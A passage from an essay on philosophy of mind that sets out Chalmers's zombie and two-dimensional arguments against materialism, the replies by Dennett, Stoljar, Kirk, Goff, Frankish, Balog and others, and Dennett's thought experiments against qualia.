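The usual remedy is to call something conceivable only if reasoning without observation can't rule it out. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers distinguishes what a person can't rule out on first consideration from what even an ideal reasoner couldn't rule out. Most people would see nothing wrong with the denial of a very complicated theorem, but an ideal reasoner would find the contradiction. Only the ideal kind of conceivability is supposed to guarantee possibility.

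People can also misdescribe what they have imagined. Someone might think they had imagined Fermat's last theorem being false when they had only imagined famous mathematicians wrongly announcing a counterexample. For this reason, Chalmers distinguishes failing to find a contradiction in a situation from imagining a coherent situation whose details one can fill in. He thinks zombies are conceivable in both ways.

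Chalmers argues that we can often know what an ideal reasoner could rule out, even though none of us is one. For example, we know that even an ideal reasoner couldn't work out whether there is a table in the next room without looking. He is right about the table, but zombies might be more like the complicated theorem. To show that they are not, we need some reason to think that the idea of a zombie contains no hidden contradiction.

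### Five supports for the conceivability of zombies

Chalmers thinks zombies are obviously conceivable, and compares them to a mile-high unicycle. Nobody has built one, but the description contains no contradiction, and he thinks anyone who disagrees should point one out. For readers who don't find the conceivability of zombies obvious, he offers five overlapping arguments.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, the homunculus-head, supports the zombie argument. Suppose tiny people disable your brain and take over its work, leaving the rest of your body intact. Each does the job of one neuron, using a cell phone to receive and pass on the signals that neuron would have handled. Your body goes on walking and talking because the same pattern of signals controls it. In another version, the people of a large nation such as China act as the neurons, communicating by radio to control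 a robot body.

Many people doubt that such a system would be conscious. Some functionalists say it would be, and Chalmers suspects they are right, but his argument only requires that we can coherently suppose the system has no experience. The next step is to replace each tiny person with a neuron while keeping the pattern of signals the same. If the supposition was coherent before, it is hard to see how neurons could make it contradictory. But the system is now an exact physical duplicate of you, so supposing that it has no experience means supposing that a zombie exists.

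The example is useful because we are so used to brains and consciousness going together that we may mistake a familiar connection for a logical one. An opponent could object that nobody can imagine billions of neurons in detail. Chalmers answers that neural detail could matter only through the more sophisticated processes it makes possible, and that we can imagine those as sophisticated as we like. The earlier step is more vulnerable, because someone who thinks that being conscious simply means having the right functional organisation will say that the tiny people and their phones are conscious by definition.

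In the inverted spectrum case, a physical duplicate of you has blue experiences where you have red ones, and red experiences where you have blue ones. Your duplicate still calls blood "red". If this is coherent, the physical facts don't settle which experiences people have. Critics point out that we seem to distinguish more shades of red than of yellow, so swapping those two colours would create odd mismatches between what people experience and what they do. Chalmers responds by describing simpler creatures that see exactly two colours, with no such difference between them. It seems coherent that two of these creatures could be physically identical and have their experiences swapped.

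Physicalism would also be false if a physical duplicate of a person could have different experiences from that person. This possibility would establish less than the possibility of zombies, because the physical facts might still settle that the duplicate has experiences of some kind. Even a small difference would refute physicalism, such as the duplicate briefly experiencing a slightly different shade at one point in the background of their visual field.

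**How we know about consciousness.** Chalmers argues that someone who knew every physical fact about the universe would have no reason to believe in experience unless they had it themselves. They could learn that certain organisms talk about mysterious inner feelings, but he says they might most naturally conclude that there was only talk and no experience. He thinks only acquaintance with our own experience makes this conclusion unreasonable. Similarly, philosophers worry about how we can know that other people have minds, but not about how we can know that other countries have economies, because enough physical information would settle that. Chalmers concedes a lot to illusionists here, since they accept the conclusion he says an outsider might draw and doubt that acquaintance gives us any better evidence.

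In 1982 Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has never seen any other colours. She has learned everything about the physics of light and how the brain processes colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she does learn a new fact, she could not have worked it out from the physical facts. Jackson used this as a direct argument against physicalism. Chalmers also uses it to support the claim that reasoning alone can't rule out zombies.

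To deduce from physical facts that someone is conscious, we would need a definition of "conscious" that physical facts could satisfy. We have a rough one for "alive", which mostly concerns what organisms do. The only serious candidate for "conscious" is also functional, for example that a state is conscious if the person can report it. Chalmers thinks this changes the subject, and says we might as well define "world peace" as "a ham sandwich". He adds that functional concepts have vague boundaries. Whether a mouse has beliefs depends partly on where we draw the line, but whether there is something it is like to be a mouse does not seem to be up to us.

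The other four arguments depend heavily on this last one. If a functional definition were correct, the homunculus-head would be conscious, the physical facts would settle what everyone's experiences are like, and Mary could have worked out everything about red before leaving her room. Chalmers calls the functional definition the most coherent way for a materialist to resist, though he thinks it is clearly wrong.

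### Water and H2O

Even if zombies are conceivable, there is a well-known difficulty in inferring that they are possible, which Chalmers tries to address with his two-dimensional argument.

Let P be the complete microphysical truth about our world, and let Q be some truth about experience, such as that someone is phenomenally conscious. Then P & ¬Q ("P and not Q") describes a world physically like ours in which Q is false. Mendonça and Menezes (2023) reconstruct the argument in *A Scrutiny of the Two-Dimensional Argument Against Physicalism*. They express physicalism about experience as □(P ⊃ Q), meaning that Q is true in every possible world where P is true. This is equivalent to ¬◇(P & ¬Q), meaning that P & ¬Q is not true in any possible world.

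The difficulty comes from sentences such as "Water is not H2O". Reasoning alone can't show that this is false; people had to discover what water is made of. But Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that because water is H2O, it could not have been anything else. So "Water is not H2O" seems to be conceivable but impossible, and a physicalist can hope that the same is true of zombies.

Chalmers responds that a word like "water" has two intensions. An intension is a rule that determines what the word refers to in each possible world.

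- The primary intension gives what the word would refer to if that world turned out to be the actual one. For "water" this is roughly the clear, drinkable liquid in the oceans and lakes, which Chalmers calls "watery stuff".
- The secondary intension gives what the word picks out in that world when we treat it as a way things might have been, and keep fixed what the word refers to in our own world. For "water" this is H2O.

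We can work out the primary intension of "water" by thinking about what we would say in different cases, but we need chemistry to discover the secondary one. The two intensions pick out different things on Putnam's Twin Earth, where the watery stuff is another substance, XYZ, and in a mixed world with XYZ in its oceans and H2O in its lakes.

| World | Liquid in the oceans | Liquid in the lakes | "Water" refers to this if the world is actual (primary) | "Water" refers to this if the world is only a way things might have been (secondary) |
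|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ours | H2O | H2O | H2O | H2O |
| Twin Earth | XYZ | XYZ | XYZ | H2O, so nothing in the oceans or lakes |
| Mixed world | XYZ | H2O | Both liquids | H2O, so only the liquid in the lakes |

The sentence "Water is not H2O" is true at Twin Earth according to its primary intension, because if chemists discovered that our own oceans and lakes had contained XYZ all along, we should conclude that water is not H2O. Chalmers calls a sentence 1-possible if it is true at one or more worlds according to its primary intension. But if we accept that our water is H2O, and think of Twin Earth as a way things might have been, we should say that its oceans contain no water, only something that looks like it. According to its secondary intension, the sentence is false at Twin Earth and at every other world, so it is not 2-possible.

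A person who conceives that water is not H2O has imagined a world that really is possible, but has misdescribed it. Chalmers thinks that all of Kripke's standard examples work like this. He concludes that they are compatible with the principle his argument needs, that whatever is ideally conceivable is 1-possible. That compatibility doesn't prove the principle, and Mendonça and Menezes argue that the case for assuming that every coherently imagined world corresponds to a real possible world is circular.

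### Why the escape does not work for pain

If the principle is right, we are imagining a possible world when we imagine a zombie, and a physicalist has to say that we misdescribe it. A physicalist could say that the zombie does have pain, since its C-fibres are firing, but lacks what we might call "painy stuff", the thing that feels like pain. This is the reverse of Twin Earth, where there is watery stuff but no water.

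Kripke argues that this makes no sense. Heat can exist without anyone feeling it, and something other than heat could cause the same sensation, because the sensation is distinct from the molecular motion that causes it. We pick out heat by an effect it happens to have on us, but we pick out pain by how it feels. Anything that feels like pain is pain, and if C-fibres fire in someone who doesn't feel pain, there is no pain. In Chalmers's terms, the primary and secondary intensions of "pain" are the same, and so are those of "conscious". Illusionists will disagree with Kripke here, since they think a pain can seem to have a felt quality that it doesn't have.

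Chalmers adds that a physicalist gains little by insisting that the two intensions of "conscious" are different, because the imagined world still lacks something ours has, the feel itself, whatever we call it. Similarly, a possible world physically identical to ours but with no watery stuff would refute physicalism about water just as well as one with no H2O. Kripke was more cautious, and said only that such considerations "tell heavily against the usual forms of materialism".

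### The exit to Russellian monism

A physicalist might instead deny that the zombie world is physically identical to ours. Physicists describe mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration and attracting other masses. As Bertrand Russell noted in 1927, this leaves open what mass is in itself. Suppose a property M plays the role of mass in our world, and another property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", plays it in some other world. Physicists in that world could write the same equations. But if "mass" names M, as "water" names H2O, there is no mass there. P would be true at that world according to its primary intension and false according to its secondary one.

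When we imagine zombies, we may be keeping everything that physics describes but unknowingly changing the intrinsic nature of matter, which may be what makes us conscious. Russellian monism is the view that this intrinsic nature does make us conscious. These intrinsic properties might themselves be phenomenal, or they might be "protophenomenal", meaning that they are not experiences but constitute experiences when combined in the right way.

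Chalmers did not always think that physical words work like this. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers wrote that we would call anything an electron if it played the role of an electron, whatever its hidden nature. Chalmers later found it more plausible that words such as "mass" name the property that actually plays the role. His full argument therefore has an exit built into it:

1. Even an ideal reasoner could conceive of P & ¬Q.
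2. Whatever is conceivable in this ideal sense is 1-possible.
3. If P & ¬Q is 1-possible, it is also 2-possible, unless Russellian monism is true.
4. Materialism is false if P & ¬Q is 2-possible.
5. So either materialism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Chalmers allows that Russellian monism may count as a form of physicalism. He thinks it would be a very unusual form, though, one that resembles dualism and that many physicalists will not want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that defenders of the view seem unable to explain why the hidden properties in our world produce consciousness when different properties playing the same roles in other possible worlds do not.

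The argument also needs the added condition that P is all there is. Physicalism is a claim about our world, so a physicalist can admit that some other world contains everything physical in ours plus a few ghosts with experiences of their own. Suppose Q is a negative truth, such as that nobody ever has a certain strange experience. If one of the ghosts has it, P is true in that world and Q is false, but this doesn't threaten physicalism about our world. Chalmers handles this by adding to P a "that's all" statement, that the world contains nothing beyond what P requires. Alternatively, we can choose a positive truth for Q, such as that someone is in pain.

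Finally, the argument works only if Q is true. Chalmers's opening premise in *The Conscious Mind* is that there are conscious experiences in our world. Most physicalists who reject the argument accept this premise and object to another one. But if Q is the claim that somebody has phenomenal properties, and illusionists are right that nobody does, then P & ¬Q is true of the actual world, and its possibility is no evidence against physicalism.

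## Replies to the zombie argument

To answer the zombie argument, illusionists need only deny that zombies lack anything we have. Most physicalists think people do have phenomenal properties, so they have to find a different mistake in the argument. Some deny that zombies are conceivable. Others accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible, and a few argue that the same style of reasoning would prove physicalism just as well.

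### Denying that zombies are conceivable

Dennett thinks that people who say they can imagine zombies have not tried hard enough. In a 1995 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he complains that they "end up imagining something that violates their own definition". He describes consciousness as "a huge complex of many different informational capacities" rather than one separate thing. A zombie has all of these capacities, since it has a brain exactly like ours. If Dennett is right about what consciousness is, a zombie would therefore be conscious, which contradicts the definition of a zombie.

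Chalmers replies that the idea of a zombie contains a hidden contradiction only if "conscious" means something functional, which he denies. Dennett's reply therefore works only for someone who accepts a functional account of consciousness. That person must also say that Mary, the scientist raised in a black-and-white room, learns no new fact when she first sees red.

Other critics say that nobody really imagines a zombie. They argue that people who try picture a body and a brain, which conscious people also have, and that there is nothing further to picture. Chalmers answers that we can easily imagine absences, such as a world without angels or one containing only a single particle.

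Daniel Stoljar objects that to conceive of a zombie properly, we would have to hold all the relevant physical facts fixed, and we probably don't know them all. Someone who knew the formula of water but nothing about how its molecules attract one another could easily imagine a glass of H2O that was not liquid at room temperature. Zombies may seem conceivable because we are similarly ignorant. Stoljar can therefore hold that physical facts explain consciousness without saying how they do.

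Chalmers asks what the missing facts in Stoljar's reply would be about. If they are more facts about structure and change, he thinks they will leave the same gap as the facts we already have. If they concern the intrinsic nature of matter, Stoljar's view is a form of Russellian monism, which Chalmers's conclusion already allows. Either way, a physicalist who follows Stoljar has to rely on facts that nobody can yet describe.

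### Qualia that do nothing

Robert Kirk argues that the idea of a zombie leads to a contradiction. If a zombie world is conceivable, then we can also conceive of adding whatever nonphysical ingredient would make its inhabitants conscious. Brain processes might produce the added qualia, and the qualia might match those processes in structure, but they would have no effects because physical causes already account for everything that happens in that world.

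Suppose that one of these people had a toothache yesterday and remembers it today. Attending to an experience, comparing it with another and remembering it are all causal processes. Inert qualia can't take part in them, so the brain must carry them out alone. Yesterday's ache had no effect on the brain, so today's memory would be the same if the ache had never occurred. Kirk concludes that these people would have no "epistemic contact" with their qualia, even though qualia were meant to be what people attend to and remember.

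According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers answers this kind of objection by appealing to acquaintance. He suggests that the mere presence of a quale alongside the right brain process can make a thought be about that quale, even if the quale doesn't cause the thought. This is easier to accept for a current ache than for one that ended yesterday. But Kirk has to assume that attending to something or remembering it requires being affected by it, and a dualist who believes in acquaintance will reject that.

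### Pleasure that makes people scream

If feelings can vary independently of behaviour, creatures stranger than zombies should also be possible. In Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought*, the philosopher Philip Goff describes pain-pleasure inverts, who behave exactly as we do but feel pleasure where we feel pain, and vice versa. If you stab one, it feels great pleasure, which causes it to scream and run away. Eating gives it terrible pain, which causes it to keep eating.

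Goff admits that inverts seem nonsensical, but thinks that anyone who accepts that zombies are conceivable must accept that inverts are too. Someone could take this as a reason to side with Dennett and reject both. Goff accepts both, and concludes that there is a further mystery about why feelings and behaviour fit together so sensibly when they could have been paired in countless other ways. Philosophers call this fit psychophysical harmony. Natural selection doesn't explain it, because it favours whichever feeling gets a creature away from danger, and in the inverts' world that feeling is pleasure. Some philosophers see the harmony as evidence for God. Goff prefers to explain it by laws of nature that work from the future to the present and move the world towards a goal, such as agreement between consciousness and behaviour.

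That is a lot to accept in order to keep zombies conceivable, and Goff may be wrong that everyone who thinks zombies are conceivable has to accept it. Perhaps part of what makes something pain is that anyone who feels it is inclined to avoid it. Inverts would then be incoherent, but zombies might not be, since they feel nothing. But a dualist who said this would be admitting some link in meaning between feeling and behaviour, and a functionalist could ask why the link goes no further.

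### From conceivable to possible

Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They say that pain is a brain state, just as water is H2O, so neither pain nor the brain state could exist without the other. Chalmers uses his two-dimensional argument to reject this comparison, on the ground that anything that feels like pain is pain.

Polcyn (2011), in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism and Its Semantic Premise*, describes how physicalists can use this answer against Chalmers. Let Q\* be the experience of seeing blue and P\* the brain state that physicalists identify with it.

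1. Q\* is P\*, but only observation could tell us so.
2. The concepts of Q\* and P\* each pick out the same thing in every possible world.
3. So every possible world that duplicates ours physically also contains Q\*.
4. Neither concept picks out its object by a feature that the object merely happens to have, as "water" does by being watery. So the primary and secondary intensions are the same.
5. So P & ¬Q is not true at any possible world even according to its primary intension, although it is conceivable.

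A dualist will object that the first of the argument's five lines assumes what is in dispute. Polcyn replies that physicalists only need the five lines to be consistent. On Polcyn's reading, Chalmers's case for linking conceivability to possibility depends on the assumption that every necessary truth known by observation works like "Water is H2O". If truths about experience could be an exception, the link is unjustified.

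Chalmers calls an exception of this kind a "strong necessity". He argues that there are no clear examples elsewhere, and that a physicalist who relies on this one must either explain it or accept it as a brute fact, like a fundamental law of nature.

Howell (2008), in *The Two-Dimensionalist Reductio*, argues that Chalmers's principle, that whatever is conceivable is possible, undermines itself. It seems conceivable that some conceivable worlds are not possible, so the principle implies that this could be true. But this is a claim about all possible worlds, so if it is true in one, it is true in every one, including ours, and the principle is false. Chalmers answers a similar argument about a God who exists necessarily by saying that reason alone establishes the principle, so an ideal reasoner could not conceive of its being false. Howell objects that if we can be wrong about what an ideal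 reasoner could conceive in this case, we have less reason to trust our judgment that zombies are conceivable.

### Two concepts of one thing

If experiences are brain states, physicalists need to explain why the two seem so different. Many appeal to phenomenal concepts, which people use to think of an experience in terms of how it feels. On this approach, which Stoljar named the phenomenal concept strategy, people think about one property in two very different ways. Carruthers and Veillet point out in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* that however much someone learns about the brain, they can always think that all of it might be true and this feeling might still be absent. Defenders of the strategy say that the phenomenal concept makes this thought possible, and would do so even if the feeling were a brain state.

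Brian Loar compared phenomenal concepts to the ability to recognise a certain sort of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. A walker and a botanist can have concepts of the same sort of cactus, though nobody could tell from the concepts alone that they match. Chalmers objects that the walker recognises the cactus by the visual experience it causes, whereas Loar says that phenomenal concepts pick out feelings directly. Chalmers sees no reason to expect that, without an intermediary, two such different concepts would pick out the same thing.

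Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin emphasise that we use separate mental faculties to imagine brains and feelings. Chalmers answers that we also use separate processes to think about colours and shapes. Those processes explain why we can conceive of red squares, but nobody concludes from this that red squares are impossible.

David Papineau models phenomenal concepts on quotation. He thinks they have the form "That state: ___", with the experience itself filling the blank, as a word fills the space between quotation marks. *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) defends a similar account. When you think about water, it doesn't matter exactly which neurons make up the thought, but when you think about a pain you are having, the pain is part of the thought, and that is why the thought is about pain. Since the thought doesn't pick out pain by any physical or functional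 description, no amount of reasoning from the physical facts will lead to it. Zombies would therefore be conceivable even in a purely physical world.

### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers (2006) argues in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* that no version of the strategy can work. Let C be the claim that people have whatever special feature the strategy ascribes to their phenomenal concepts. Our "epistemic situation" includes which of our beliefs about consciousness are true, which are justified and which give us substantial knowledge. For the strategy to succeed, P, the complete physical truth about the world, has to explain C, and C has to explain our epistemic situation.

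1. If P & ¬C is conceivable, the physical facts do not explain C.
2. If P & ¬C is not conceivable, C does not explain our epistemic situation.
3. So either the physical facts do not explain C, or C does not explain our epistemic situation.

Line 1 is supported in the same way as the original explanatory gap. If we can conceive of physical duplicates of people who lack the special feature, then someone who knew all the physical facts could still wonder why anyone has it. For example, suppose the feature is direct acquaintance with one's own experience. Acquaintance might explain what Mary learns when she sees red, but acquaintance itself is as hard to explain physically as what she learns.

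Line 2 depends on three further claims, which require only that zombies be conceivable:

- If P & ¬C is not conceivable, zombies have the special feature.
- Zombies do not share our epistemic situation.
- If zombies have the feature but don't share our epistemic situation, the feature doesn't explain it.

Chalmers supports the claim that zombies don't share our situation by imagining two zombies arguing. One insists that they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond anything functional, and the other denies it. If two people had this argument in our world, Chalmers and the physicalists he is addressing would side with the one who believes in consciousness. But in the zombie world, the sceptic seems to be right.

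Chalmers also imagines Zombie Mary leaving her black-and-white room. She becomes able to group red things by sight, and she can think "I am in this state now". But he thinks she learns nothing that corresponds to what it is like to see red, because there is nothing for her to learn.

Balog accepts both results that Chalmers meant to be damaging. If we describe C in physical terms, the physical facts explain C, but C doesn't explain why we seem to have such a full grasp of our experiences. If we describe C in phenomenal terms, it does explain this, but the physical facts don't explain C. According to physicalism, these are two descriptions of one fact, and whether one fact gives a satisfying explanation of another can depend on how we describe them. So Chalmers has found a second explanatory gap, but he needs the same disputed step from what is conceivable to what is possible to conclude that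 there is a gap in nature.

Chalmers thinks this defence makes the strategy useless, because an explanation with a gap of its own won't give physicalists a good reason to reject the step, and those who already have one don't need the strategy. Balog has the more limited aim of showing that physicalism is consistent with everything that makes dualism attractive. That means conceding that reasoning alone doesn't compel dualists to give up their view either, and that understanding consciousness may be beyond us.

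Murillo-Lara objects to line 2 instead. Zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have. If sharing our epistemic situation requires having all of our psychological attributes, then zombies don't share it, and we can't use them to test what the special feature can explain. An illusionist would go further and deny that our situation differs from that of zombies, since our beliefs about phenomenal properties would be as mistaken as theirs.

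### Anti-zombies

*The anti-zombie argument* (Frankish, 2007) uses the step from conceivability to possibility to reach the opposite conclusion. An anti-zombie is a physical duplicate of a person, with the same experiences but no nonphysical properties. If physicalism is true, we are all anti-zombies.

1. Anti-zombies are conceivable.
2. If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If anti-zombies are possible, consciousness is physical.
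4. So consciousness is physical.

The mere possibility of anti-zombies would settle what we are like, odd as that may seem. If they are possible, there is a possible world where the physical facts alone are enough for consciousness. Any world with the same physical facts, including ours, must then contain consciousness. This rules out a zombie world, so the zombie and anti-zombie arguments can't both be sound. Dualists who rely on zombies therefore have to show that anti-zombies are not conceivable.

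Frankish thinks defenders of the zombie argument have no useful way to show that anti-zombies are inconceivable. They can't appeal to the zombie argument itself, because it is sound only if anti-zombies are inconceivable. If they have a separate proof that experience isn't physical, they no longer need the zombie argument. They could say that anti-zombies are harder to imagine than zombies, but that proves little. It is hard to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person, but reasoning alone can't rule it out.

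Chalmers has replied to a related argument by Peter Marton and Scott Sturgeon, which starts from the claim that materialism about consciousness is conceivable. He says materialism may seem conceivable at first, but this isn't obvious on reflection, and many people find it very hard to imagine that consciousness is a physical process. He adds that if zombies are conceivable and his principle is a truth of reason, then reason shows that materialism is false. Frankish answers that a physicalist can begin with anti-zombies and show in the same way that zombies are inconceivable.

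Chalmers also allows that the principle could exempt claims about what is necessary. That would block Marton's and Sturgeon's arguments but not Frankish's, which only requires us to imagine one world and the creatures in it.

Anti-zombies may be harder to conceive of than Frankish suggests. Someone who imagines a brain and a feeling together may have imagined a dualist world, where one merely accompanies the other, and it isn't clear what they would have to add to imagine that the two are the same. But the zombie argument requires anti-zombies to be incoherent, and this doubt doesn't show that they are. Frankish presents the anti-zombie argument mainly as a way to neutralise the zombie argument. To use it as a proof of physicalism, one would have to show that zombies are inconceivable, as Dennett tried to do.

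### Zombie philosophers

Katalin Balog objected in 1999 that a zombie could make the same argument and be wrong. A zombie world would contain a zombie Chalmers, who would write the same books and argue from the conceivability of zombies to the falsity of physicalism. His conclusion would be false, because everything in his world is physical. Balog thinks that if the premises are true when Chalmers states them, they are also true when the zombie does. She concludes that the reasoning must contain a mistake in both cases.

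Whether this works depends on what zombies' words mean. When a zombie smells roasting coffee and says that he loves the smell, it isn't obvious whether he is lying, mistaken or saying something true about one of his brain states. According to Chalmers, Balog holds that a zombie's phrase "phenomenal consciousness" refers to a brain state, so a zombie who claims to have it is right. A drawback of this view is that the zombie who insists he is conscious in more than a functional sense wins the zombies' debate.

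Chalmers thinks the zombie's claim is false. His own argument tacitly assumes that someone is phenomenally conscious. The zombie's version of this premise is false, so the zombie's argument fails for a reason that doesn't apply to his own. But the zombie Chalmers would say the same to a zombie Balog, with equal conviction. The real Chalmers can only say that his acquaintance with his experience gives him evidence that his zombie twin lacks.

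### Are we zombies, then?

Illusionists think that our claim to have phenomenal experience is false, just as the same claim is false when zombies make it in their world. Chalmers agrees that his argument would fail if we had no phenomenal experience.

If phenomenal experience is an illusion, it seems to follow that we are zombies. Frankish accepts this in the technical sense, in which a zombie is a creature like us but without phenomenal properties. But Chalmers also says that in a zombie "all is dark inside", and Frankish denies that this describes us.

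Illusionists reply by distinguishing two meanings of "what it is like". In the first sense, an experience is like something if it has phenomenal properties. In the second, it is like something for a person if the person is aware of it through introspection. This awareness consists in how the brain represents its own states. Illusionists say that our experiences are like something only in the second sense. A zombie's brain has the same introspective mechanisms as ours, so in this sense there is something it is like to be a zombie too. Frankish thinks people who picture darkness inside a zombie are illegitimately imagining a creature with different powers of introspection.

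A zombie looking at a ripe tomato would say that it saw a vivid red, and would remember the colour and perhaps enjoy it, in the functional sense of those words. People with blindsight, by contrast, can respond to things that they say they cannot see. It is therefore a mistake, though a tempting one, to picture a zombie as having blindsight for everything.

A realist can reply that a creature could represent itself as having a rich inner life and still have none. Frankish doubts that this is obvious, and adds that the illusion could involve more than beliefs. It could include a complex array of introspectable sensory states that set off many other thoughts, motives and emotions. He holds that if we knew everything about these states and our access to them, we could not clearly imagine a creature that had them all but had no inner life like ours. Frankish concedes that this is easy to say and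 that illusionists still have to explain how it can be true. To do that, they need something close to Dennett's claim that people imagine zombies badly, so their reply doesn't entirely avoid the dispute about what we can conceive.

The other drawback is giving up Q, which most people on both sides consider the safest premise in the argument. David Braddon-Mitchell asks what we would say if an oracle told us that the world is purely physical, and thinks we would conclude that consciousness is physical, not that it doesn't exist. Chalmers agrees, because he thinks we are more certain that we are conscious than we are of any philosophical theory of consciousness. An illusionist could draw the same conclusion, since illusionists accept that people have conscious experiences. They doubt only that we can be equally certain that these experiences have phenomenal properties.

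## Dennett's thought experiments against qualia

Illusionists need a reason to doubt that people know their own phenomenal properties as well as they think. Dennett tried to give one in *Quining Qualia*, using fifteen short thought experiments about tastes, colours and sounds. The verb "quine", which refers to the philosopher W. V. Quine, comes from a satirical dictionary and means to deny firmly that something real or important exists.

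Dennett uses his thought experiments, which he calls intuition pumps, to bring out conflicts among intuitions that readers already have. He doesn't offer a formal proof that no property is at once ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly known, because he thinks the everyday idea of qualia is too confused for that.

Suppose a winery replaces its tasters with a machine that analyses each sample and prints a verdict, such as "a flamboyant and velvety Pinot, though lacking in stamina". The machine might be more accurate than any human, but most people would insist that it doesn't enjoy the taste as we do. Dennett thinks this reaction depends on an earlier mistake. We can correctly say that orange juice tastes sweeter before pancakes and maple syrup than after. In his view, the mistake is to assume that "the way the juice tastes" names a property that would remain if we set aside all the causes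 of the experience and all its effects on what we think and do.

### Chase and Sanborn

Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn taste coffee for Maxwell House, and their job is to keep the flavour constant from year to year. Both loved the coffee when they started about six years ago, and neither likes it now. Chase says it tastes the same to him as ever, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says his standards are the same, but that something has gone wrong with his taste buds or some other part of his perceptual machinery, so the coffee no longer tastes as it did.

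Either Chase or Sanborn could be wrong. Chase's qualia may have shifted too slowly for him to notice while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn may be misremembering the old taste, like an adult who goes back to a childhood classroom and finds the desks smaller than expected. Or each man's qualia and standards may both have changed a little. To rule out a mistake, Chase would have to compare today's taste with the taste of six years ago, but he has only his memory to go on, and he would feel just as sure if that memory had drifted.

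Other people could test Chase's and Sanborn's accounts. If Chase can't recognise a coffee that he tasted a few minutes earlier, we should doubt what he says about how coffee tasted six years ago. If he does very well in blind tastings and knows a lot about coffee, his account becomes more plausible. A physiologist might find a fault early in the pathway from Sanborn's taste buds, which would support Sanborn's account. But these tests work best when the qualia have changed a great deal and the reactions to them hardly at all, or the reverse. Chase's behaviour depends on both his qualia and his reactions to them, so it can't show exactly how much each has changed.

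More detailed brain evidence would not remove the difficulty. Imagine that a surgeon rewires Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. He eventually adapts, and again describes and chooses foods as he did before the surgery. Neuroscientists trace this to a change in the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. If qualia arise before this comparison, his are still abnormal, and he doesn't notice because he now misremembers how things used to taste. If they arise after it, his qualia are back to normal. A complete map of the process would not tell us where in it qualia arise. Asking Chase wouldn't settle this either, because his opinion is what we were trying to check.

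Scientists could use the word "qualia" for some stage they can detect. But then Chase would know about his qualia much as he knows whether he has a fever. Feeling feverish is some evidence, but a thermometer reading is better. Dennett concludes that such properties aren't directly known in the way qualia were meant to be.

### Red grass and a yellow sky

Memory causes the same problem when the change is sudden. Locke asked in 1690 whether two people see the same colours, and even a cable carrying one person's visual experience into the other's brain wouldn't answer the question. If the sky looked yellow to the second person, a technician could reverse the plug so that it looked blue, but nothing would show which orientation was correct.

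Philosophers therefore compared one person's experiences at different times. In their example, you wake up one morning to find that the grass looks red and the sky looks yellow, though nobody else notices a change. It seems obvious that your qualia have changed. Dennett replies that a surgeon could produce this effect in two ways. One operation swaps signals early in the visual system, perhaps in the optic nerve, and so inverts your qualia. The other leaves those pathways alone and alters the links through which your brain compares today's colours with past ones, so your qualia stay the same but you react to them as if they were new. You would be equally astonished either way, and you couldn't tell by introspection which operation you had undergone.

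### An acquired taste

These cases all assume that a quale is separate from a person's reaction to it. Chase could give up that assumption. In Dennett's story, his wife tells him not to be silly, because adding the dislike changes the experience. An experienced beer drinker might similarly say that if beer still tasted the way it did at the first sip, he would never have gone on drinking it, so the taste he enjoys now must be a different one.

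If a taste includes the taster's reaction to it, Chase can't be wrong in the way Sanborn's case suggests, since his new dislike guarantees that the taste has changed. But then the taste isn't intrinsic, because it depends partly on his reaction. Believers in qualia can keep the quale intrinsic by separating it from the reactions, but then they can't claim to know it directly. Dennett expects most people to find that their ordinary idea of a taste doesn't tell them which option to choose. For example, if a pill makes you like cauliflower, you still recognise the taste as cauliflower, but you may well hesitate to say that it tastes the way it used to.

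A believer in qualia will feel that the question must have a right answer, even if nobody can find it. Dennett compares it with a question about people who wear spectacles that turn everything upside down. After several days they get about remarkably well, and we can ask whether their visual field has turned the right way up again or the rest of their mind has turned upside down to match. Dennett thinks only a naive view of vision would require an answer, because the visual field isn't the right way up or upside down apart from how the person is disposed to react to it. This is persuasive about orientation, but a realist about qualia could accept it and still think redness is different.

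Dennett concedes that experiences are hard to describe and vary from person to person. Even if a bird book describes an osprey's cry very well, you will still learn something when you hear one. He explains this with an old spy trick. Two agents tear a Jell-O box in half, and each recognises the other by the matching piece. The torn edge is so complicated that the only practical way to specify its shape is to point to the other half. Similarly, our senses respond to properties too complicated for us to describe, so we can only refer to them as whatever we are responding to.

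Training can reduce this difficulty. The open bottom string of a guitar seems to make a simple sound. If you play it again while lightly touching the string halfway along, you hear a purer note an octave higher, and you can then pick out that note when you next play the open string. The sound that seemed simple and indescribable has parts, which is some evidence that we tend to mistake the limits of our descriptions for features of the experience.

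### No theatre in the brain

In his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett attacked the picture of the mind that makes it seem Chase's qualia must occur in some particular place. Descartes thought the senses send their information to the pineal gland, where the mind becomes aware of it. Few scientists now believe in Descartes's immaterial mind, but Dennett thinks many still imagine a place in the brain where everything comes together and becomes conscious. He calls this place the Cartesian Theater.

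In a 1992 article, Dennett and Kinsbourne argue against the idea that experience comes together at one place in the brain for an inner spectator to observe. Different parts of the brain detect colour, shape and movement at slightly different times, and nothing in the brain's anatomy suggests a final meeting point. Once one part has detected a feature, no inner spectator needs to detect it again. Dennett and Kinsbourne propose a "Multiple Drafts" model, in which the brain continually revises many overlapping interpretations and no single version is official.

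They ask us to imagine that a long-haired woman without glasses jogs past. A minute later you sincerely report that she was wearing glasses, because you have mixed her up with someone you saw long ago. This could have happened in two ways:

- You first saw her without glasses, and the old memory then altered your memory of her. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this Orwellian, after the officials in *1984* who rewrite history.
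- The old memory interfered before you became conscious of her, so you hallucinated the glasses from the start and remember this correctly. They call this Stalinesque, after show trials, which really took place but presented false evidence.

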